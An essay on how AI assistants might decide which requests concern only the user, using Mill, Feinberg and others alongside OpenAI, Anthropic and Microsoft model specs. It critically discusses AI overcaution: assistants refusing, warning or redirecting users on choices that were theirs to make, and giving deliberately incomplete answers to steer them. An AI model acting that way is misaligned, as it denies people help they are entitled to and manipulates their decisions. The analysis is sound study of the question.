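# How AI Systems Should Classify Which Acts Affect Only the Chooser

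## Background: acts that affect only the chooser

A self-regarding act is an act whose significant effects fall on the person who chooses it, or on others who have freely agreed to bear them. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over when anyone else may interfere with such acts. The argument now bears on AI assistants because developers tell them to respect people's choices about their own lives. To follow that instruction, an assistant has to work out whether each request involves such a choice.

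Suppose a man asks an assistant to plan a solo winter climb, a woman asks how to come off a medicine her doctor prescribed, and a parent asks for help taking a child off a treatment.

All three would probably say that the decision is theirs. The climber has the strongest claim because he is the one who will be on the mountain, though a rescue team may have to go up after him. The woman's body is her own, but her claim may be weaker if she has misunderstood what the medicine does, or if the illness it treats is causing her wish to stop. The parent ordinarily has authority over the child's care, but the child will live with the result. The child is therefore a third party, which here means someone the act affects who is neither the user nor a consenting participant. For each request, the assistant has to work out whose decision it is before choosing how much to help. It can't rely on the wording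 alone, because "I want to stop the treatment" could come from the woman or the parent.

### Mill's harm principle

Most later writers start from the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Under this principle, society may force a person to do something, or to stop, only to protect other people from harm. The person's own good, whether physical or moral, is "not a sufficient warrant." Mill meant the principle to limit both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, which he thought could be more oppressive.

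Mill's principle restricts compulsion but hardly restricts talk. Mill thinks a person's own good is a good reason to argue with him, persuade him or even beg him, but not to force him or make him suffer if he does otherwise. Since most of what an assistant does is talk, the principle leaves it much room to tell the climber that his plan is foolish.

The principle protects the part of life in which, as Mill puts it in the fourth chapter, it is "chiefly" the individual who has an interest. The word "chiefly" is important because almost every act affects somebody else a little, and Mill had tests for which of those effects count. When none of them count, Mill thought a person should have "perfect freedom, legal and social, to do the action and stand the consequences."

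Mill meant the harm principle for adults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, by Gerald Dworkin, describes Mill as placing the burden of proof on anyone who wants to override a sane adult for the adult's own good, but on whoever objects when the person being overridden is a child. The harm principle therefore gives little support to the parent's request, because the parent is choosing for someone else who is too young for Mill's presumption of liberty.

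Mill gave two reasons for the protection. The first is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin's review of *Against Autonomy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Mill meant each person cares most about their own well-being and best knows their own feelings and circumstances. Readers often take Mill to mean that everyone is the best judge of what is good for them, but he did not say this, and it is easy to refute. The climber knows what the mountain means to him and how he copes with cold and fear, while an assistant has only a few lines of text. The climber may still be badly wrong about avalanches, which is consistent with Mill's claim.

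Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) holds that the argument from good results establishes only a presumption against interfering. That presumption no longer holds in a case where someone else really does know better.

The second reason is that choosing one's own life has value in itself, whoever knows better. A person's own way of arranging his life is best, Mill wrote, "because it is his own mode." He granted that somebody might be steered onto a good path without exercising judgement, but asked what such a person would be worth as a human being. On this view, the climber loses something when others take the decision away from him, even if he would have chosen badly. Dworkin argued in a 1972 essay that this argument too leaves room for some paternalism. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom he was defending.

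The difference between the two reasons is likely to grow as AI systems improve. If a model can predict the effects of stopping a medicine better than most patients can, that weakens the first reason, at least on questions of fact, but does not change the second.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good. Under Dworkin's definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one party's act or omission is paternalistic towards another if it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, the other has not consented, and the first party acts or refrains only because it believes this will promote the other's welfare, interests or values. Because of the last condition, whether an interference is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. For example, a ranger who closes a winter route is acting paternalistically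 if the aim is to save climbers from themselves, but not if it is to spare the rescue team.

Individuals, as well as governments, can act paternalistically. In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) gives as a paradigm case a woman whose love of loud concerts is destroying her hearing, and whose friend hides her car keys so that she misses one.

Soft paternalism is the view that one may interfere with a person's choice only when it is not voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. Its best-known defender is the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In a 1971 formulation that appears in Hausman (2018), *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism*, he would let the state prevent conduct that harms only the person engaging in it when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. He thought this innocuous enough for even Mill to accept,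 and Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge suggests that Feinberg was right. In the case of the woman and her medicine, soft paternalism allows someone to delay her only long enough to learn whether she understands what stopping will do. If she does and still wants to stop, it allows no further interference.

Hard paternalism is the view that one may sometimes interfere even with an informed and voluntary choice. A hard paternalist could agree that the woman understands everything and still stop her.

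In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly defends laws that override people's choices for their own good on a large scale. She starts from a case that few people would dispute. Someone is about to drink antifreeze, believing it is a sports drink, and will not listen, so a bystander should grab the drinker's arm. Conly thinks ordinary life is full of essentially similar situations, because psychologists have shown how regularly people reason their way into results they do not want. She argues that education and incentives have not solved this, so the state should take some options away, for instance by banning cigarettes. The aim is to help people reach their own goals, and Conly rejects imposing better ones.

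Conly's most awkward point for anyone sorting choices into kinds is that there is no sharp line between soft and hard paternalism. A motorcyclist without a helmet has heard the statistics and "sort of" knows the danger, so it is unclear whether the choice is informed. Conly doubts that any neutral standard could settle the question, and she compares costs and benefits instead of drawing a line. Richard Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) partly supports her, arguing that the principled objections to hard paternalism fail even for people who accept a right to self-determination.

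In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin replies that Conly's examples mostly protect health, and people do not rank health above everything else. Some cancer patients, for example, refuse chemotherapy to keep their fertility. In medicine, competent patients have an absolute right to decide on their own treatment, even though some are known to decide against their health. Dworkin does not see how a theory that counts only consequences can justify such a right. His reply seems strong in the case of the woman's medicine, but it does less to defend the distinction between informed and uninformed choices, which really is blurred.

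Even so, Conly's book offers little support for an assistant overruling its users. She argues for legislation by elected governments, and expressly not for individuals interfering with one another. She also would not let the state choose people's spouses or careers, because she thinks nobody knows enough about a particular person to predict what will work. After four messages with the climber, an assistant is in a worse position than the state to make such a prediction.

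### Whether declining to help is paternalistic

An AI assistant cannot hide someone's car keys to stop them from driving. If it refuses to help a man plan a climb, he can buy a guidebook. It may therefore seem that a refusal, even an irritating one, interferes with nothing and so cannot be paternalistic.

Dworkin calls interference the trickiest of his three conditions to define. He imagines a father who doesn't trust one child with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the first child's behalf. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has limited. An assistant's refusal is similar, since most users have no right to its help. But Dworkin also counts withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference. Facts about a medicine that the woman is already taking come close to being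 that kind of information.

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, resolved the difficulty in 2000 by defining paternalism in terms of distrust rather than interference. On her definition, which Hausman sets out in full, behaviour towards another person is paternalistic when it aims to affect that person or what is properly theirs to control, substitutes one's own judgement for theirs on that matter, and does so because one thinks one's own judgement is better. Paternalistic behaviour need not involve force, and it can be an omission. In an example Hausman adapts from Shiffrin, Martha refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because she believes Mary would be better off working it out alone. The refusal is paternalistic even though it leaves Mary as free as before, because Martha has decided for her.

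Whether an omission is paternalistic can depend on the reason for it. *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (Cornell, 2015) describes a host who serves no dessert. The omission is paternalistic if the host thinks the guests are getting fat, but not if the host is short of money.

Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, takes a similar view of omissions, holding that it is paternalistic to withhold information from someone for their own good because this tries to steer their decision from outside. Giving them reasons is not paternalistic, since they still use their own judgement to decide. By this standard, an assistant may tell the climber that the snowpack is dangerous and urge him to take a partner, but it acts paternalistically if it withholds the route description because it does not trust him to weigh the danger.

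Shiffrin's account relies on motive, and it is doubtful whether a language model has motives or distrusts anyone. Cornell avoids this problem by locating the wrong in what an act expresses, namely that the other person cannot judge well for herself. A refusal can express this even if the model has no motive. Cholbi allows that paternalism, like cruelty, can be unintentional. Another option is to ask why the developer trained the model to refuse.

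One reply to all this is that a helper may decline to take part. Mill's principle forbids compulsion, and a helper who declines has not compelled the climber to do anything. People are not generally obliged to assist with every project that is someone else's to choose. Pummer, in *Compensated altruism and moral autonomy*, goes further and argues that one may sometimes withhold help even when helping would be better for everyone, oneself included, as when a person chooses a career in music over one in medicine. Shiffrin's essay also makes room for refusals, defending courts that will not enforce exploitative contracts. Her reason is that a court need not lend its power to exploitation, not that the weaker party should be protected from a bad decision.

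The reply is right about human helpers. A mountain guide who does not want to make a winter climb need not explain why. But the reply applies less well to an AI assistant. Pummer's permission protects the helper's freedom to lead their own life, and it is not clear that an assistant has one. Shiffrin's courts refuse to take part in wronging someone, but a solo climb wrongs nobody. The company behind the assistant does have its own non-paternalistic reasons to refuse, such as legal liability.

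A refusal often has several reasons. Hausman notes that Martha's refusal also saves her trouble, and suggests testing whether the refusal would still happen if every other reason were removed. Suppose a developer has a rule against helping solo climbers. If it would keep the rule even with no lawsuits or rescue teams to consider, distrust of the climber's judgement was enough to sustain the rule; otherwise, the rule was not paternalistic.

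A refusal may also be both paternalistic and permissible, since Cholbi treats paternalism as a weighty objection that large enough benefits can outweigh. The right to decline covers only declining. An assistant that gives the woman a deliberately incomplete answer and lets her think it is complete has tampered with her decision.

### Two questions and two errors

Applying the harm principle requires knowing whom an act affects other than the person choosing, and applying soft paternalism requires knowing whether that person understands the choice, is able to make it and is making it freely. When an act has no significant effect on third parties and the user's choice meets those three conditions, Mill and Feinberg would both leave the decision with the user, and an assistant that disagrees can say so and then help.

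An assistant can misclassify a choice in either direction. Mistaken deference is leaving a choice to the user when it gravely affects others or is not voluntary, such as treating the child's treatment as a matter of the parent's taste. Mistaken intervention is refusing, warning or redirecting when the choice was the user's to make, such as answering the climber's request for a route with the number of a counselling service.

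Making a model more cautious across the board reduces mistaken deference but increases mistaken intervention. This can look like a better trade than it is, because mistaken interventions are harder to notice. Mistaken deference may lead to an injury that a family or a newspaper traces back to the conversation. After a mistaken intervention, the user usually just closes the window. The developer may never learn, for example, that a woman had discussed her decision with her doctor for a year and only wanted to know what the first weeks would be like.

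## What AI developers tell their models to do

Developers try to avoid both mistaken deference and mistaken intervention partly by writing down how a model should behave, in a document usually called a model specification, or model spec. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that leading developers around the world have begun to publish specs, although little independent guidance exists on how to write one. A spec describes intended behavior, so it shows which mistakes a developer wants its models to avoid, but not how often the models make them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its own spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

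### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI made the change because more capable models will meet situations that their instructions do not address, and they need some grasp of human intentions and values to handle them.

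Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports how OpenAI explains each value, and these values can favour different responses to the climber's request. Faithfulness means helping people pursue what matters to them, and human agency means strengthening their ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Both favour giving him the route. Harm minimisation includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what the model does, and one foreseeable consequence of describing the route well is that he attempts it. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, who might include the rescue team. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation, but that does not settle how much the risk to the climber himself should count as harm.

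The most direct guidance comes from OpenAI, in a passage about what users really want that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI warns against a model that follows instructions only literally, chases immediate approval, or "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model that does the last of these substitutes its own judgement for the person's, "risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, an overlooked consequence, or more time to think. For instance, if a user might later regret an angry email, the model can say so before the user sends it. But it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the model should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them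 be idiots.

This is close to Shiffrin's definition of paternalism, and it leaves the model as free to argue as Mill would. The model could ask the woman who wants to come off her medicine whether she has a plan in case the illness returns, but it could not decide that she would really rather stay on the medicine and shape its answer to keep her on it.

The difference between those two is smaller than it looks. In a conversation, the model chooses which overlooked consequences to mention. If it gives four reasons for staying on the medicine and none for stopping, it has steered her, even if every sentence is true and the decision is still formally hers. To avoid this, as well as being truthful, the model would have to choose considerations by how much they bear on her decision, whichever option they favor.

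### The older structure, and what survives of it

In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) stated an aim to "maximize users' autonomy and ability to use and customize the tool", as far as that was safe and feasible. Much of this autonomy is control over the assistant, such as being able to make it swear, which is very different from making the final decision about one's own medical treatment.

The edition gave every rule a level of authority, which determined who could change it. OpenAI preferred to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, where even the context of a request can override them, and one stated reason was to "avoid being paternalistic". In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it again cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons for this chain of command. The rules that matter most for self-regarding risk sat higher up:

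| Rule in the October 2025 edition | Level | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encourage or enable self-harm | Root | Nobody outside OpenAI, and no message in a conversation |
| Try to prevent imminent real-world harm | Root | As above |
| Do not facilitate illicit behaviour | Root | As above |
| Comply with applicable laws | System | OpenAI, including through system messages |
| Give information on medical, legal and financial matters without definitive advice | Developer | Businesses building on the model |
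| Support users in mental health discussions | User | Those businesses, or the user, by explicit instruction |

Users could change much of the assistant's behavior but not the rule on self-harm. The rule applied even when a user had not mentioned self-harm, if the context strongly suggested a risk to life. OpenAI's example was someone who had lost a job and asked where to buy rope. The rule also covered delusions and mania, and the example there was a sleepless user who wanted to fly to Iceland the next day.

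Most dangerous activities are not self-harm, and for those the rule on imminent harm mattered more. It required the model to consider how risky the activity was and how much skill the user would need to do it safely. OpenAI illustrated this with two video calls. In one, the user gestures at a chainsaw and asks how to use it. The approved answer assumes the user is a beginner, recommends professional guidance and gives no instructions. In the other, the user asks about chopping vegetables. OpenAI approves a reply that points out the user's loose grip and suggests a video, but marks a reply that only recommends professional guidance as a violation because it "refuses to be helpful".

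A solo winter climb is closer to the chainsaw example. If the model extended that example to the climber, it would assume he was new to the mountains unless he had said otherwise, and send him to a guide. That is sensible advice for a beginner but a mistaken intervention for a man with twenty winters of experience, though he can correct it in a sentence. Another weakness of the chainsaw answer is that someone already holding the saw may well start cutting without any advice.

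The woman's request fell mainly under the rule on medical information. OpenAI wanted the model to explain what might be happening and what to watch for, say briefly that it was not a licensed professional, and leave definitive advice to those who were. This was a developer-level rule, so a clinic could relax it in an app for its own patients. More generally, OpenAI compared the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision.

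Much of this structure is still in place. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 edition leaves the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, and users can still explicitly override user-level principles. OpenAI also kept its "red-line" principles unchanged. One of them commits OpenAI to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, which would seem to include what happens when someone stops a medicine suddenly. Constantin does not list the ban on enabling self-harm among the changes and reports that firm limits remain where people need protection, but a short news article could easily omit a change of wording.

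OpenAI did change its account of what root rules are for. Mowshowitz finds that it now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on private information and breaches of the law. He thinks this change is bad, though he grants that most of the key elements are in both editions.

Valuing human agency may also differ in practice from maximising autonomy. Respecting a choice and strengthening someone's ability to choose usually recommend the same thing, but not when the choice itself weakens that ability, as years of heavy drinking can. A model told to strengthen agency then has a reason to discourage the drinking, while a model told only to respect autonomy lacks that reason. Mill used similar reasoning when he refused to let people sell themselves into slavery, but he meant it as a narrow exception. A model that applied it to every habit that clouds the mind would leave users considerably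 fewer choices than Mill did.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models treats legal activities that are dangerous only to the user as a separate case, in which Claude has to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy. The constitution also sets defaults that operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) or users may change.

Anthropic thus comes closer than OpenAI did in 2025 to treating self-regarding risk as a category. The climber would fall into or near that category before anyone asked how dangerous the climb was. Anthropic's approach still differs from Mill's because it involves weighing, so a large enough danger to the user could in principle outweigh the user's choice. It is closer to Cholbi's view, which also weighs paternalism against its benefits.

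Mill would not object if Claude added a warning because the user's welfare was at risk, but withholding the route for that reason would be paternalistic by Shiffrin's definition.

The two companies also differ in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as deontological, or rules about which actions to take, and contrasts them with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks the latest edition widened the gap, partly by dropping whole sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. OpenAI had classed those sections as style guidance, but he thinks they deserved a higher status. One advantage of explicit rules, which OpenAI itself pointed out in 2025, is that they make a model more predictable for its users than one that works out every answer from high-level principles. They work badly when no single rule settles a case. The request from the parent who wants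 to take a child off a treatment could fall under the rules on medical information, imminent harm and the law all at once, and a model of good character might do better by recognizing that the decision affects a child.

*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page text meant to guide the company's models from 2027. The code focuses on keeping humans in meaningful control of superintelligence. This means control by people in general over AI, so a model could accept it completely, shutting down whenever told to, and still lecture the climber.

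### What counts as "only" the user

Neither OpenAI's older wording nor Anthropic's category specifies which matters are the user's own. OpenAI's basic goals in 2025 included preventing serious harm "to users or others", without indicating that the two might call for different treatment. Its rule on hazardous information barred detailed steps for activities that "could harm people or property". Read literally, the rule covers a route description for the climber, since he is a person the climb could harm. OpenAI is very unlikely to have meant that, given how it handled the kitchen knife, but readers have to infer the limit themselves.

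Anthropic's "only" has the opposite problem. Taken strictly, it excludes almost every act, since the climber may have a family, and volunteers may have to go up to rescue him. Mill avoided this by writing "chiefly". Any workable reading has to discount some effects on others, and it needs a principle for doing so. It also has to account for willing companions. If the climber takes a partner who knows the risks as well as he does, he is no longer the only one in danger, but no one has a stronger claim against the climb than before.

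One of OpenAI's own examples suggests an answer. A user who is no longer sure about their boyfriend asks whether to break up with him, and the approved reply begins by telling the user that "only you can decide what's right for you". OpenAI leaves the decision with the user even though it will affect the boyfriend, perhaps more than a climb affects anyone. The natural explanation is that he has no right to the relationship continuing. If that is right, whether an effect wrongs someone or overrides a claim they have matters more than how large the effect is. OpenAI did not draw this conclusion, and a model trained on the example might learn something much narrower about romantic advice.

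### Whether legality does the sorting

Anthropic's category covers legal activities, and in 2025 OpenAI told its models to refuse help with illicit ones. Both companies therefore rely partly on the law to classify acts, but legality is an imperfect guide to whether an act affects only the chooser. Possessing a drug for one's own use is a crime in many places, even when it puts nobody else at risk. Many lawful decisions, including some that parents make about their children's care, mainly affect someone other than the person deciding.

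Suppose a ranger closes the climber's route for the winter. The danger is the same as the day before. But if the climber tells the model that he plans to go past the barrier, then under the 2025 rule the model should refuse, even if it would have given the same description to someone who had not mentioned the closure. OpenAI's stated reason was that helping a user who has declared an illicit aim would amount to endorsing it. This is a concern about complicity, like Shiffrin's reason for courts to decline to enforce exploitative contracts, so the refusal need not be paternalistic. However, the rule gives the climber a reason to withhold his plans, which makes it harder for the model to give him useful information about the snow.

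The same rule forbade the model to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible, because a user who can see which answer will get them help will give that answer. On a careful reading, the rule is compatible with the short delay that soft paternalism allows for asking questions, since it banned questions about whether the user was up to something illicit, and not questions about what the woman knows about stopping her medicine. But a model could easily learn from it that any questions before helping are unwelcome.

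Relying on the law still has some merit. Legislators decide in public, and voters can remove them. An assistant that helps with whatever is lawful leaves hard paternalism to legislators, as Conly would want. But laws vary, which makes this approach difficult in practice. OpenAI noted in 2025 that the relevant law may depend on where the developer and the user are, and a model often has no information about where the user is.

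If OpenAI's root rules now give more weight to legality, as Mowshowitz reports, a rule about physical harm could be less likely to block help with self-regarding acts that are lawful but dangerous. Help with unlawful acts that endanger nobody else could become harder to get.

### Why suicide is an exception

The ban on enabling self-harm was OpenAI's clearest refusal in 2025 to defer to the user. OpenAI made no exception for an informed and settled choice, and gave no reason. The reason cannot be legality, because the rule did not refer to the law and attempting suicide is not a crime in many countries. Nor can it be the risk of death, because mountain climbers accept that risk too. OpenAI may have had in mind that climbers hope to come back, but that difference does not obviously matter under Mill's principle.

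Soft paternalism explains the ban better. A wish to die often comes from an illness or a crisis that distorts judgement, and a model reading a few messages cannot rule this out. Feinberg would permit interference until someone can. The edition's layout supports this reading, since OpenAI put self-harm in the same section as delusions and mania, which may also impair judgement. But a soft paternalist would lift the ban once the choice had proved voluntary, and OpenAI did not provide for that.

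A company can also ban something to protect itself. The edition opened with a list of OpenAI's goals that included protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". By Hausman's test, a ban that OpenAI would keep for that reason alone is not paternalistic. A ban could also be hard paternalism, if it rests on the view that some losses are too great to leave to anyone's choice.

The reason for the exception matters because it determines which acts the exception covers. The edition's definitions did not include "self-harm". In one of its examples, a user who hates being fat asks how to starve without other people noticing. The approved answer declines and offers to look for other ways to reach the goal. OpenAI put this example under mental health support, which a user could override by explicit instruction. If starving oneself counts as self-harm, the root rule on self-harm also applies,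 and the user can't override it. If the ban exists because the person's judgement may have failed, it should cover someone with an eating disorder but perhaps not a hunger striker with a clear political aim. If it exists because of the physical damage, it should cover both, and it becomes hard to explain why it doesn't cover heavy smoking.

### Examples that leave hard cases open

Developers can fill gaps like these with worked examples, which show a model how to apply a vague rule. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the 2026 Model Spec is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined answers", meaning that several considerations point to the same response. Neither a model nor a human reader can tell which consideration decided the answer, so the example gives little help when those considerations conflict. He had already listed such conflicts, between rules at the same level, among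 his longer-term worries in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier edition.

The criticism applies to the angry email example. The user is upset, waiting would do almost no harm, and somebody else will receive the message. Any one of these facts would justify a word of caution. The example illustrates a passage about paternalism, but sending the email is not clearly a self-regarding choice. The starvation example has the same fault because the user is in distress, the practice is dangerous, and the request involves hiding it from other people. If the user were not in distress but were planning a long religious fast and would rather the family did not fuss, the example would no longer settle what the model should do.

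Easy examples are useful because they establish the ordinary response, and a model that gets them wrong will not handle harder ones. Developers may hesitate to publish verdicts on cases where reasonable people disagree, since every verdict will draw objections, but a model will encounter those cases anyway and generalise from whatever examples it has.

In places, OpenAI's October 2025 edition had already shown how to avoid the problem by pairing examples that differ only in the fact that changes the answer. In one pair, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should refuse if the user has said they want to build it. Otherwise it should do the arithmetic, because merely mentioning a bomb is no reason to refuse. In another pair, someone leaves a pan on a lit stove, and the model should say nothing until it sees dark smoke.

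The same method would suit self-regarding risk. A spec could give the climber's request twice, once with him alone and once with his ten-year-old on the rope. It could give the woman's request once after she has talked it over with her doctor and once when she believes the medicine is a vitamin. A third pair could present the same dangerous climb on a legally open route and on a closed one, which would force the developer to say whether the law or the danger determines how the model should respond.

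## Checking who else is affected

A climber with a ten-year-old on the rope is clearly affecting someone else. Most effects on other people are less obvious, such as a sister's worry or the cost of a rescue helicopter. An assistant needs some way to decide which of these effects make the climb more than the climber's own business. Critics of Mill have long argued that there is no good way to decide, because every act affects other people.

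### Stephen's objection

The English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen pressed this argument in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). In his best-known statement of it (cited from the 1874 second edition in Saunders, *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*), he compared dividing acts into those that regard oneself and those that regard others to dividing them into acts that happen in time and acts that happen in space. The second division is impossible because every act happens at some time and in some place. Stephen thought the first was just as hopeless because every act does or may affect both oneself and others, and he called the distinction "altogether fallacious and unfounded."

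In The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation*, a chapter from a book on Mill, the philosopher C. L. Ten writes that critics think this would leave Mill's principle protecting only acts so trivial that nobody ever thought of suppressing them.

Mill had put the same objection to himself in 1859. His imagined critic argues that nobody is "an entirely isolated being", so a man who ruins his health also hurts those who depend on him, may become a burden on them, and sets a bad example. Mill admitted most of this, agreeing that the harm people do to themselves can seriously affect those close to them and, to a lesser degree, society. He and Stephen therefore disagreed less about whether such effects exist than about which of them justify interfering.

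### Which effects Mill counted

Directness is one of Mill's tests, but it can't be the only one. When he writes in his first chapter of conduct that affects only the person himself, he means that it does so "directly, and in the first instance". This excludes remote effects, such as the slightly lower tax revenue when a man takes a winter off work to climb. But a child whose father dies on a mountain is also affected indirectly, through what happened to the father, and Mill would certainly not ignore the child.

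Mill's better test, in the fourth chapter, is whether the person violates a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone. If a man drinks until he can't pay his debts or support his family, Mill would allow others to blame him and perhaps punish him. He would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but nobody simply for being drunk. He extends the test to any "definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or the public. Conduct that breaches no specific duty and causes no perceptible hurt to any identifiable person except the chooser does only what Mill calls constructive injury, which he thinks society can bear for the sake of freedom.

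An assistant can't work from a list of self-regarding activities. A policeman's drinking is self-regarding at home on Saturday night but not at work on Monday, so the assistant has to classify each act in its circumstances.

Mill blames the drinker for failing his family and creditors, and would blame him equally if he had put the money he owed them into a prudent investment. An assistant can check its own judgment with a similar comparison. If it would worry about the children of a father who climbs, but not about those of a father who takes an equally dangerous job on a fishing boat, it is probably reacting to the climbing rather than the risk to the children.

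### Interests, wrongs and consent

Mill did not explain exactly what separates damage from other unwelcome effects. The political theorist J. C. Rees argued in a 1960 paper that Mill cared about effects on people's interests, not every effect on them. The Victorian Web chapter explains that someone may suffer from another person's conduct only because he is unusually sensitive. Saying that the conduct affects his interests is a stronger claim, because it appeals to some standard of what matters. Rees took that standard from society. Gray (1979), in *Mill*, quotes him as saying that interests "depend for their existence on social recognition", which separates them from passing whims.

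The philosopher Richard Wollheim objected that this makes Mill's principle conservative and relativistic. If the majority decides what counts as an interest, it also decides how much freedom everyone else has, which is the power Mill wanted to limit. Gray gives the example of a committed puritan who claims an interest in the moral environment in which his children grow up. If enough people agree with him, Rees has no obvious way to reject the claim.

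Ted Honderich tried to repair the account by asking what people's interests ought to be, judged by what produces the most happiness overall. Ten argues that Mill's principle would then be redundant, since one could apply the test of happiness directly. He also doubts that Mill distinguished interests from effects, because Mill uses the two words interchangeably. He still credits Rees with showing that Mill meant to distinguish between kinds of effect.

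Wollheim's objection is especially a problem for language models. A model learns from human writing which complaints people take seriously, so Rees's standard may be the easiest for it to apply. In a town where nearly everybody thinks a neighbour's loss of faith injures them, a model that relied on local opinion would class leaving the religion as harming others.

Feinberg's account depends less on opinion. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) summarises his earlier volumes as holding that an act harms someone only if it both sets back their interests and wrongs them by violating their rights. On this definition, the break-up in OpenAI's example does not harm the boyfriend. The drawback is that an assistant needs a view about what rights people have, and Feinberg admits that his principle, once refined for practical use, has lost "all semblance" of moral neutrality.

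Feinberg's definition of harm also excludes setbacks that a person has agreed to, because he relies on the old legal maxim that nobody can be wronged by something they consent to. Saunders thinks consent matters more than the distinction between self-regarding acts and others. He points out that Mill protects both conduct that affects only the person himself and conduct that affects others with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". Even if Stephen were right that no conduct affects only the person himself, the second kind would remain, and it may be the larger of the two.

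Saunders also rules out classifying an act by whether it affects the user more than anyone else. By that test, a man could set fire to his own house with a lodger asleep inside, as long as he stood to lose more than the lodger. But society may prevent serious harm to others, however much the act matters to the person doing it.

### Offence, grief, bad example and public costs

Offence is the easiest effect to deal with. Mill thought there was "no parity" between a person's attachment to his own opinion and someone else's annoyance that he holds it, any more than between an owner's wish to keep a purse and a thief's wish to take it. Rees can dismiss offence too, unless most people share it. But Feinberg lets the law protect unwilling witnesses from some offensive conduct. He would weigh how intense the offence is and how easily people can avoid it against how much the conduct matters to the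 person and whether it could happen elsewhere. He does not think a liberal can punish private, harmless conduct only because other people are upset to know that it goes on. Requests to an assistant are usually about private conduct, so offence should rarely affect how it classifies them.

Grief is a harder case because the people who feel it have lost something. Mill says that a man whose bad habits grieve his family deserves reproach for unkindness, but that he would deserve it just as much for a harmless habit that pained them. On Rees's account grief seems to count heavily, since most societies recognise that relatives have an interest in one another's survival. Feinberg agrees that they have this interest, and holds that harming a son can also harm his mother if she has a stake in his welfare. When the son risks his own life, she stands to lose just as much, but if he is an adult and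 owes her no support, it is hard to say which of her rights he violates. Feinberg's definition therefore classes the climb as self-regarding, even though her loss would be terrible. The same distinction between suffering a loss and being wronged applies, far more painfully, when a family loses someone to suicide.

Mill's answer about bad example is the weakest of the four. He argues that if conduct really damages the person, seeing it should put others off, because they will see the damage too. This works for a drunk in the street but works badly for winter climbing, where others see the summit photographs that survivors publish. Feinberg treats imitative harms separately, and Rees would have to show that people have an interest in not being tempted. A better reply is that adults who copy the climber are making their own choice. The assistant has an even smaller part in the copying than the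 climber does, because nobody else sees their conversation.

A temperance campaigner complained that the drink trade profited from a misery "I am taxed to support", and Mill accused him of claiming a right to have everybody else behave perfectly. This is unfair to taxpayers, who can resent paying for a rescue helicopter without claiming such a right. They have an interest in their money by both Rees's standard and Feinberg's. But one rescue costs each of them almost nothing, and Feinberg sets aside trifling harms, as the law does. The costs of many rescues add up, and for harms that accumulate, Feinberg wants rules that avoid both blanket permission and blanket prohibition. Mill also says that each person must bear a fair share of the burden of protecting society. Both ideas support something like compulsory rescue insurance, which would have to come from a legislature rather than an assistant.

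### A procedure

These arguments suggest five steps for deciding whether a request concerns only the user.

1. **List the people the act could affect.** The list should include people who cannot speak up in the conversation, such as young children. Feinberg would include a child who will later be born with an injury suffered in the womb.
2. **Ask whether each of them has consented.** Consent counts only from adults who know what they are agreeing to and could have refused. Anyone who has given it comes off the list.
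3. **Ask whether the act would set back an interest or only displease someone.** Safety, health, money and care are interests. People who would merely dislike or disapprove of the act come off the list.
4. **Estimate the probability, severity and reversibility of the setback.** The comparison should be with risks that people ordinarily impose on one another, for instance by driving, and not with the risk to the user.
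5. **Ask whether the user owes any of these people a specific duty.** A duty can make a fairly small risk count.

The act is not self-regarding if someone is still on the list after the third step and the risk to them is substantial in itself or the user has a duty not to expose them to it. Neither Mill nor Feinberg gives a number for "substantial", so a developer would have to choose one or leave it to the model's judgement.

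Most requests need only the first three steps. If the woman who wants to stop taking her medicine has a husband who would rather she stayed on it, the assistant takes him off the list at the third step unless her illness puts him at risk. In the parent's case, the assistant puts the child on the list at once and cannot remove them even if they consent, so it has to go on to consider the risks and duties.

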